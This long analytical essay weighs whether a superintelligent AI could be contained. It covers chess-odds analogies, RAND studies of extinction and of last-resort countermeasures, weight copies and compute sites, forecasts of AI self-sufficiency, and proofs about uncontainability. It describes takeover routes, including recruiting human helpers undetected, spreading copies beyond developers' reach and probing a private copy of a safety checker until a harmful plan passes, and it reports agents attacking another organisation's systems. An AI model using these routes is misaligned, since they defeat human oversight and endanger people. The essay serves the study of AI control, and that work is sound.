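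If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can limit an AI's power without limiting its intelligence. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can require two people to approve every large payment, however clever the software that requests it. In the original essay, they favour audits, monitoring and the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. To them, controlling AI in these ways doesn't seem particularly hard.

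*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, defends the concept of superintelligence by comparing intelligence to size. It is hard to say whether a forty-foot snake six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew. This answers the objection that superintelligence is incoherent but not the point about power, because a very intelligent system could still lack the means to do much.

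Alexander's evidence about adoption bears more directly on power. One survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another, 51% of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Alexander argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had pointed to hospitals and courts that took decades to adopt new prediction tools. The doctors in the survey mostly didn't wait for their hospitals to decide, which matters because a rule limiting what an AI can do only works if people keep following it.

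Alexander also compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Strong passwords and spam filters stop ordinary criminals, but they won't stop a determined state. So besides securing their computers, intelligence agencies try to make sure that none of their employees work for the enemy. Alexander concludes that we should avoid having such an opponent by building AI with acceptable goals. The comparison is a good argument against relying on a single kind of defence. But Mossad has a government's money and thousands of trained people, and an AI would first have to obtain something comparable.

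*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. It says the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, but they can hire people who are, such as physicists. An AI could also hire people, as well as other AIs. The essay also objects that comparing AI with "people plus AI" decides the result in advance, since any improvement in AI also improves the side that combines it with people. In chess, according to the essay, the human stopped contributing anything to human-computer teams around 2013, though Garry Kasparov argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest computer alone.

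Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but consider it a special case, because they think chess rewards fast calculation much more than forecasting elections does. The reply notes that people had reached about 40% accuracy at predicting protein structures when AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90%. This shows that human performance in a scientific field can be far from the limit, but elections may be different. The reply also reports that AI forecasters have overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and that a simple extrapolation has them catching up by mid-2027. Matching the best human forecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people.

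A more serious problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is that "people who use AI" can only mean people whose AI does what they want. In a conflict, a hostile AI would have whatever resources it had acquired, and people would have their institutions and the AI systems they could still trust. If many of those systems were about as capable as the hostile AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's view could hold even at very high levels of intelligence. But if every advanced system shared the same hidden goal, people would have to rely on weaker tools.

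### What a head start is worth in chess

Chess allows us to put numbers on the difference between skill and resources. Players have ratings, and a player whose rating is *D* points higher than their opponent's has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points this gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
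|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. In odds matches, the stronger side starts with fewer. In 2007, the program Rybka started each game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won the match 5½ to 2½. In 2020, the program Komodo started each game a knight down against another grandmaster, David Smerdon, and lost 5 to 1.

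Komodo's rating was very roughly 900 points higher than Smerdon's, although the two ratings come from different lists and are hard to compare. With all its pieces, Komodo would have been expected to score about 0.994 per game. Without the knight, it scored one point in six games, or 0.17 per game, which is the expected score of a player about 280 points weaker than Smerdon. Playing without the knight therefore lowered its performance by almost 1,200 rating points. Six games are far too few for a precise figure, but Smerdon would have had almost no chance in an ordinary match.

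Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, to play without a knight, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games. The programs avoid exchanging pieces and set problems that people find hard to solve quickly. A handicap that was enough against one superhuman player may therefore not be enough against a better one, or one that has practised playing at a disadvantage.

Humanity would start a conflict with AI with the armies, the power stations, nearly all the money and eight billion people, which is a far larger advantage than an extra knight in chess. Alexander's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this "humans' legacy advantage" and treats the time an AI would need to overcome it as one of the main uncertainties. Chess shows that a player can beat a vastly more skilful opponent if given a large enough head start. It doesn't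 show whether humanity's head start is large enough, because nobody has measured skill at winning a war against humanity or how much of that skill our resources would offset.

Some differences between chess and open conflict favour the AI. Chess players take turns, so thinking a million times faster gives a player no extra moves. They can also see the whole board and know that a game is in progress, whereas Sable makes a lot of progress before people realise they have an opponent. In open conflict, an AI could also bribe people on the other side and invent new tools, which a chess program can't do.

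Chess also differs from a real conflict in ways that favour people. A chess program can play millions of practice games under exactly the rules it will face later, but an AI couldn't rehearse a takeover of the actual world. People also aren't bound by fixed rules, as chess players are. They can disconnect computers, recruit other AIs, or change the laws on what machines may own. They can also choose not to build such an AI.

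### Could it kill everyone?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then looked for one. According to the technology site The Sociable, they examined nuclear war, the release of pathogens, and deliberate damage to the climate through geoengineering as routes to extinction.

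Humans are hard to wipe out because there are so many of us, spread over so much of the Earth. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, even if an AI started it. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, and found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause.

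To cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help or at least hide its actions from them, and be able to keep running after the people who maintained its machines had died. Vermeer and colleagues therefore didn't expect AI to cause extinction by accident. They also thought the difficulty of the task would probably give people time to notice and respond.

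The study is useful evidence that high intelligence alone would not make it easy to kill everyone. But killing everyone is much harder than defeating humanity. If 800,000 scattered survivors faced an AI that had working factories and robots, humanity would already have lost, and the AI could kill the survivors later. An AI could also take control and leave most people alive.

The last requirement, being able to manage without human maintenance, matters most for a takeover. An AI that killed the engineers who ran its power stations would soon lose its electricity, so it would have to spare a large part of the workforce or replace it first. This is why Sable needs robots. Replacing the workforce would take mines, chip factories and a great many machines. People would probably notice most of these, although they might welcome them as ordinary economic growth. MIRI could object that a superintelligence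 might find a route that RAND's experts hadn't thought of, but it would still have to solve the problem of maintenance.

### Persuasion and hacking today

Two of the powers that takeover stories rely on already exist to some degree. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, showing that AI systems can break into other organisations' computers without a person telling them to.

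*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled trial on persuasion that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In it, 900 people held short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as their age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it did not do significantly better than people.

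By the chess formula, 64% corresponds to an advantage of about 100 rating points, which is real but much smaller than Komodo's. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, testing 19 models on almost 77,000 people. The most persuasive setup moved people's political opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made much more difference than tailoring its messages to the individual, and the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so current ones may be more persuasive.

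However, people give up nothing by changing their minds about a political question. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, and point out that most persuasion tests don't measure this. In one of the tests with higher stakes, people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies with cases in which chatbots have been linked to suicides, and with the case of a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a chatbot. These cases show that harmful influence can happen, but not how often it does or whether a person could have had the same effect.

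An AI trying to take over wouldn't need to persuade everyone. If only one person in 10,000 would agree to do something seriously harmful for it, it could find about 100 helpers by approaching a million people, but the other 999,900 would each have a chance to report it. It could lower that risk by asking for things that look harmless, as Sable does, or by picking out the most likely helpers from the millions of people who already talk to it every day. But the companies that run chatbots can search those conversations for signs of recruitment.

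## Could it be switched off or destroyed?

If people discovered that an AI was trying to take over, the obvious response would be to switch it off. Some writers think this would fail because the AI would be immortal, like the "immortal dictator" in Musk's warning. The word runs together three claims:

1. Software does not age.
2. Copies and backups of an AI survive the loss of any one machine.
3. An AI could keep the same goals for millions of years.

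A program can have one of these properties without the others: not aging, being hard to destroy, and having long-term goals to preserve. A program that exists only on one laptop doesn't age, but anyone can destroy it by smashing the laptop. A computer virus can survive in thousands of copies without having any long-term goals.

### Ageing and copying

The first two claims are both in Genewein and colleagues' list of digital intelligence's advantages over biological intelligence. One advantage is "substrate independence", which means that an AI can move from one computer to another, so it doesn't have to end when its hardware wears out. Another is "lossless replication". Engineers can copy an AI's memory as well as its code, so they can pause it, back it up and later restore it exactly as it was. Restoring an AI from last night's backup would lose only a day of its experience, rather than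 the lifetime of experience lost when a person dies.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but exactly the same model can run on different machines. He says this makes the model "immortal". "Mortal" computation would instead save power by exploiting the quirks of one particular piece of analog hardware, much as a brain does. Whatever such a machine had learned would be lost with it, unless a newer machine had slowly learned to imitate its outputs.

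Hinton adds that we probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. His main argument, beyond immortality, is that thousands of identical copies can study different data and pool what they learn, so digital AI may soon be much more intelligent than we are. This argument is about how fast AI can learn and doesn't address whether people could find the copies and switch them off.

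Finding and deleting every copy of a model is harder once its weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. Anyone could download them, so nobody can now be sure of deleting every copy. A company that has kept a model's weights on its own guarded servers can still delete them all.

According to the chip maker AMD, the Kimi K3 model file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. But a stored copy of a model can't do anything until someone loads it onto suitable machines.

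### Keeping the same goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most careful defence of the third claim. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued fixed goals, such as protecting democracy or enforcing a religion, for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution could store its goals in whole AI minds and consult them about any new situation, whereas we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about modern technology.

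Digital error correction would protect the stored goals from small hardware faults. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000, and with seven about 1 in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error about thirty times less likely. Better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage, and a similar method protects calculations. A calculation with *w* steps needs roughly *w* log *w* steps in its protected form, which is affordable even when *w* is enormous.

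The method fails if many errors happen together, as they would if a meteor hit the computer. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Something also has to keep replacing worn-out disks, because otherwise damaged copies will pile up until the majority are wrong.

Even if every bit is stored correctly, an AI's goals could change. An AI has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns could change its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could restart several unchanged copies of the original AI, tell them the facts in different orders, and have them discuss the answer. It could regularly reset its working AIs to a tested state and have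 other AIs supervise them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress so that its goals never had to apply to anything new.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a natural disaster would end such a regime. An asteroid impact might darken the sky for years, but AI doesn't need crops and could run on nuclear power. In the very long run, the regime would have to leave the Earth before the Sun destroyed the planet. It could also meet a more powerful alien civilisation, and eventually it would run out of usable energy. A cyberattack is a nearer danger, and might do worldwide damage in a world with a single centre of power. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are more confident that data can be preserved than that AI goals can be kept from drifting.

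Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily, and that its builders have solved the alignment problem. Both assumptions limit what the argument can show about a hostile AI. They say they don't discuss whether an AI that had seized power could build something equally stable. Such an AI would have to make sure that its copies and successors kept its goals, which is much like the problem its human developers failed to solve.

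They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that qualifies Musk's comparison. It indicates that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Coups, revolutions and invasions also remove dictators, and could remove an ageless one unless nobody was left who could organise them.

### What a running copy needs

A running AI needs specialised chips, electricity and cooling, and people to repair all of these. The companies with the most capable models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, so Kimi K3 is a useful stand-in for estimating how many sites could run a frontier model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page. AMD has run it on a single server with eight chips. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has also run on a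 single server, with eight Nvidia chips. However, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3.

*Largest AI Data Center*, a 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. If each copy of the model needs 64 H100s, which is cautious, this is enough for

20,200,000 / 64 ≈ 316,000 copies

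at the same time. The large data centres in Epoch AI's dataset account for 5.2 million of the H100-equivalents, which leaves 15 million elsewhere. If the other sites have an average of 10,000 each, there are about 1,500 of them. If the average is 1,000, there are about 15,000. These averages are guesses, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page mentions a separate database of over 500 large clusters and supercomputers, and one server can be enough. So the number of sites that could run a model like Kimi K3 is probably in the thousands.

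A much bigger model could not run at the smallest sites, but it could still run at most of the large ones. The newsletter Forward Future describes a cabinet the size of a tall refrigerator that holds 72 chips and about 21 terabytes of fast memory and draws 120 kilowatts. A model file ten times the size of Kimi K3's would take up 15.6 terabytes, so the weights would still fit in one cabinet.

This hardware also belongs to more than a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier labs together use less than half of the world's AI computing power. As Joshua Keating writes in Vox, models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so closing one wouldn't stop them. The developers can still withdraw a model everywhere if they control every copy.

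Defenders who can't destroy every copy of an AI may still be able to make it much less dangerous by taking away most of its computing power. Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre of 2026, Colossus 2, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 22,000 copies by the calculation above. An AI that lost a site like that and kept one copy running elsewhere would survive with a tiny fraction of its former capacity to think.

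### RAND's options of last resort

Switching off a hostile AI would be far harder if it were already running all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options the United States might try, each of which could conceivably work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' agreement. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios, people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

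The first option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each weapon would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 weapons, and a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and the only way to know how well data centres would withstand it is to try. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

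The second is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. The United States might be able to shut down the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters there. But stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would need the names at all. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and around 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, which depend on the internet. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to track the AI down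 without the internet.

The third option is to fight AI with AI. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed, while another would search for the AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A program able to defeat the hostile AI might itself be hard to control, and limits that kept it under control might make it too weak to win. The main advantage of this approach is that governments could give the defending programs whole data centres, while the hostile AI might have only the computers it had taken over.

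Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, even in combination, and that the priority should be to prevent such a crisis and plan for one in advance. This conclusion applies to an especially bad situation, in which the AI is or will soon be all over the world, poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and might be able to function without human maintainers. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which Vermeer says are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. If the authorities know where the AI is running, they could cut the power to that site or region with much less harm to everyone else.

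People responding to an attack by an AI may not know who or what is behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify the attacker.

### When could AI manage without people?

No present AI could function for long without human maintainers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed a milestone for when this would change, a *self-sufficient* AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With today's technology, it would have to use robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and make the wafers into chips. In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might be possible within five years and was more likely than not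 within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because their software isn't intelligent enough, and AI companies are quickly improving the software. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, because robot hands are clumsy and the machines need frequent repair.

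Repair matters because, without it, a robot workforce could stay small even if factories made millions of robots. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10.2 million, including 5.12 million in the tenth year. If each robot broke down for good after a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any one time.

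Lee also doubts that AI would have all the practical knowledge it needed. Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is so profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Some of the work is also spread across different places. A mine in Chile may need a person on site for the 1% of tasks that its machines can't do.

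Cotra mentions another possibility, in which a superintelligent AI invents tiny self-replicating machines, so it doesn't need humanoid robots. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks developing it might take decades. This route depends heavily on how quickly an AI could make discoveries that require experiments.

Both forecasts are informed guesses, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people in it. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce enough people or find enough willing helpers, and it could then take power before it was self-sufficient. Lee agrees that AI could in theory direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but hopes people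 wouldn't put up with it.

AI's dependence on people would probably fade gradually. In a later post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes the point when AI could barely keep an industry going without people from the point when people would only get in its way. Cotra thinks AI could easily take over the world if it reached the second point in producing its own chips and power.

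### Before and after a disaster

The claim about copies matters most for control before a disaster. Developers can switch off an AI while it runs only on machines they control. If copies are running in unknown places, the developers can't be sure of switching them all off. It is therefore important to keep weights secure, know where large numbers of chips are, and be ready to act quickly. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Copies also matter after a disaster, because people who had defeated an AI would have to stop anyone from restarting it from a backup.

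The claim about goals matters for whether people could recover if a hostile AI came to dominate the world. If the AI could keep its goals from drifting, people could not expect its rule to soften over time, and because software doesn't age, they could not wait for it to die. The claim doesn't address whether an AI could gain that position, since Finnveden and colleagues start from an institution that already dominates the world.

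An AI's physical dependence on people matters both before and after a takeover. Beforehand, people can withhold the chips and power it needs. Afterwards, if the AI still needed human workers, they would have some chance of regaining control, but a self-sufficient AI wouldn't need them.

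## Has it been proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Alfonseca and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that nobody can control a superintelligence. If they have, it hardly matters where its chips are or who repairs them. Their paper, a 2016 preprint that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021, concludes that total containment is impossible "due to fundamental limits inherent to computing itself". Many popular summaries took this to mean that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The paper's central theorem is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim in those summaries.

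### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever. Another program might try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds one where *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>*. This program never stops, but proving that took mathematicians more than 350 years, because it amounts to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Watching the program run would not have settled the question, since a program that has run for a year might still stop the next day.

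The halting problem asks for one method that can take any program and any input and always work out, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists:

1. Suppose somebody has written a halting-checker that is always right.
2. Use it to write a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own code as input.
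3. If the checker's answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own code. If the checker predicts that Contrary will finish, it runs for ever. If the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it finishes.
5. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

This shows that every checker fails on some programs, but a different checker may succeed on those. It therefore doesn't settle whether people can work out what a particular program will do.

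### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a machine that runs a program, R, on a description of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the result. R must be able to run any program that a computer could run. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

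Such a strategy needs a harm-checker. The proof generously assumes that somebody has already defined harm precisely, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Suppose the harm-checker is always right.
2. Choose any program T and any input I.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step hurts nobody. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that is known to harm people.
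4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Give HaltHarm's code to the harm-checker, without running it. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. This works for every T and I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no harm-checker is always right.

So far the proof is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and can take at least one harmful action. It could therefore run HaltHarm.

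The weak point in the argument is the step from what the machine can run to what it does. If a computer could run any program but its only connection to the world were a small green lamp, a checker that always answered "harmless" would be right about it, unless people began following instructions sent through the lamp. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the theorem doesn't apply to an AI whose harmful behaviour never depends on running arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, and that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

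### Phones and calculators

The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. A phone can also run almost any program, and some of the messages it can send would harm people, so no checker can correctly predict, for every program a phone might run, whether it would cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show this, because it applies equally to phones.

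CSER traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can decide which ones do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, but manufacturers still make reliable calculators. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any "sufficiently expressive" AI will behave unpredictably. Ordinary programming languages are also expressive in this sense, and people write predictable programs in them.

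Rice's theorem covers what a program does but not how it is written. A checker can easily confirm that every loop in a program has a maximum number of iterations, and any such program must finish. Engineers can therefore make some programs safe by requiring features that are easy to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, which are simple programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size and then stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known five-state program was a true busy beaver, because nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration settled these cases in 2024 and proved that the best known program, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a true busy beaver. People can therefore sometimes answer every case of a limited size even when no method covers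 all sizes. But the difficulty grows extremely fast with size. The best six-state program that the paper cites runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps, and any modern AI is vastly more complicated than that program.

### What safety without a perfect checker costs

Developers could accept a checker that is sometimes wrong. The 2021 version of the paper includes a passage missing from the preprint, which says that in the best case people would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". We accept small error rates in aircraft and medicine. An AI that was looking for the errors would be a harder case. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. An AI that ignored the checker would almost never get a harmful plan approved. If it had a private copy of the checker, it could try out a million harmful plans, and if the errors were independent, its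 chance of finding at least one that passed would be

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

Developers can make this harder by keeping the checker secret and limiting how many plans the AI can submit, but that limit also reduces how much useful work the AI can do.

Another option is a cautious checker that blocks anything it can't verify. For example, it could simulate each program for a million steps and approve only those that finish in that time without doing harm. If the simulation is accurate, this checker never approves a harmful program. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a containment strategy, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, must also let every harmless action through. The cautious checker blocks every harmless program that takes longer than a million steps, which includes most useful software.

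*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes filtering an AI's answers as an alternative. A "judge" program examines each answer, and if the judge rejects one, the system replaces it with a standard answer that the judge accepts. Every answer the system gives then meets the judge's standard, however the AI produced it. The filter makes the system slower and produces more useless answers. For example, if the judge rejected every molecule that chemists had not already tested, a drug-designing AI would never produce a new drug. The bigger problem, according to Melo and colleagues, is writing the judge. A judge can easily check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but not whether a letter to a newspaper will start a riot.

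The filter works only if the AI always finishes its answer. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build AI from parts that are certain to halt. A standard neural network qualifies, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A chatbot runs its network repeatedly until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers limit the length of the answer. An agent that calls the chatbot repeatedly needs its own limit. Such limits rule out very long tasks. Restarting the agent every week to get round this creates a new loop that the limit doesn't cover.

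Halting doesn't make an AI safe, since it could do something terrible and then stop. Halting only means that somebody could in principle check the AI's answer to every possible input. But there are 2<sup>320</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup>, possible prompts of just 40 characters at 8 bits each, so nobody could check them one by one.

The reply that real computers have finite memory faces the same difficulty. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in only 2<sup>*M*</sup> different states. If it runs without outside input for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, and so will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable for every real computer taken on its own. But with a million bits, a tiny memory by modern standards, the number of states has 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest making AI systems stop within something like 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which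 would take about two weeks on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting the class of programs "cannot be useful" for containing a superintelligence, because people would want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and such problems need a general program with information about the whole world. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary, and that researchers have formally verified an operating system, though it concedes that AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that whoever wants to deploy a system should have to show that it is safe. They point out that language models with external memory can run any program, and that nobody yet has a promising way to build a highly intelligent system without this ability. This is a good argument for caution,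 but it rests on a gap in engineering knowledge, and nobody has proved that the gap is permanent.

### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concedes that a checker could in principle verify one fixed, finite system. But AGI might rewrite itself, and the paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether a system certified as safe will still be safe after its next change. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified.

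The paper's own example contradicts this claim. In the example, a "safe" program is one that gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a program that gives an answer for only one input. A certified program therefore always becomes unsafe, so a checker that always answers "no" is always right. The claim holds for some kinds of self-modification, but not for all the kinds the paper says it covers. An AI could also keep changing forever behind a filter it could not alter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting how a system may change itself can avoid the theorem, but also prevents some self-improvement.

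The paper also argues against using one AGI to supervise another, because a weaker supervisor would miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them all would be a general AI that needed a supervisor itself. But checking can be much easier than inventing. Lean, the proof assistant that verified Claude's new algorithm for 3SUM, has no general intelligence. An AI could similarly be required to attach a proof of safety to each proposed action, and a simple program could check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this method would prevent the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs were too long. The method also works only where people can formally define "safe".

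Gumbau Mezquita also lists the drawbacks of other safeguards. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead does not account for long-term consequences, and one that pauses for inspection after every change is often unavailable. If it keeps running during the inspection, it acts before anyone has approved the change. Gumbau Mezquita writes that even if a theorem shows that some system would evade a given checker, whether a particular deployed system ever does so is an empirical question.

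### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", and offers several further arguments. One is a paradox about an AI that must follow every order literally. If somebody orders it to "Disobey!", obeying means disobeying, and disobeying means failing to follow an order.

The paradox does show that nothing can obey every possible order. This is also true of soldiers and dogs, and it isn't much of a threat, because an AI could report that the order makes no sense and still stop when told to. The paradox concerns only the most literal of the four kinds of control that Yampolskiy distinguishes. Yampolskiy's argument against the opposite extreme, letting the AI decide everything, is that it would end up serving an improved version of humanity instead of us. He gives no separate proof against the two kinds in between.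 He describes them as trade-offs between safety and control, and even says that a system at a suitable point between the extremes could be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk".

Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability is that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out predicting what a system will never do, and safety depends on predictions of that type. A beginner, for example, can't predict a chess program's next move but can be certain that a correctly written program will never make an illegal one.

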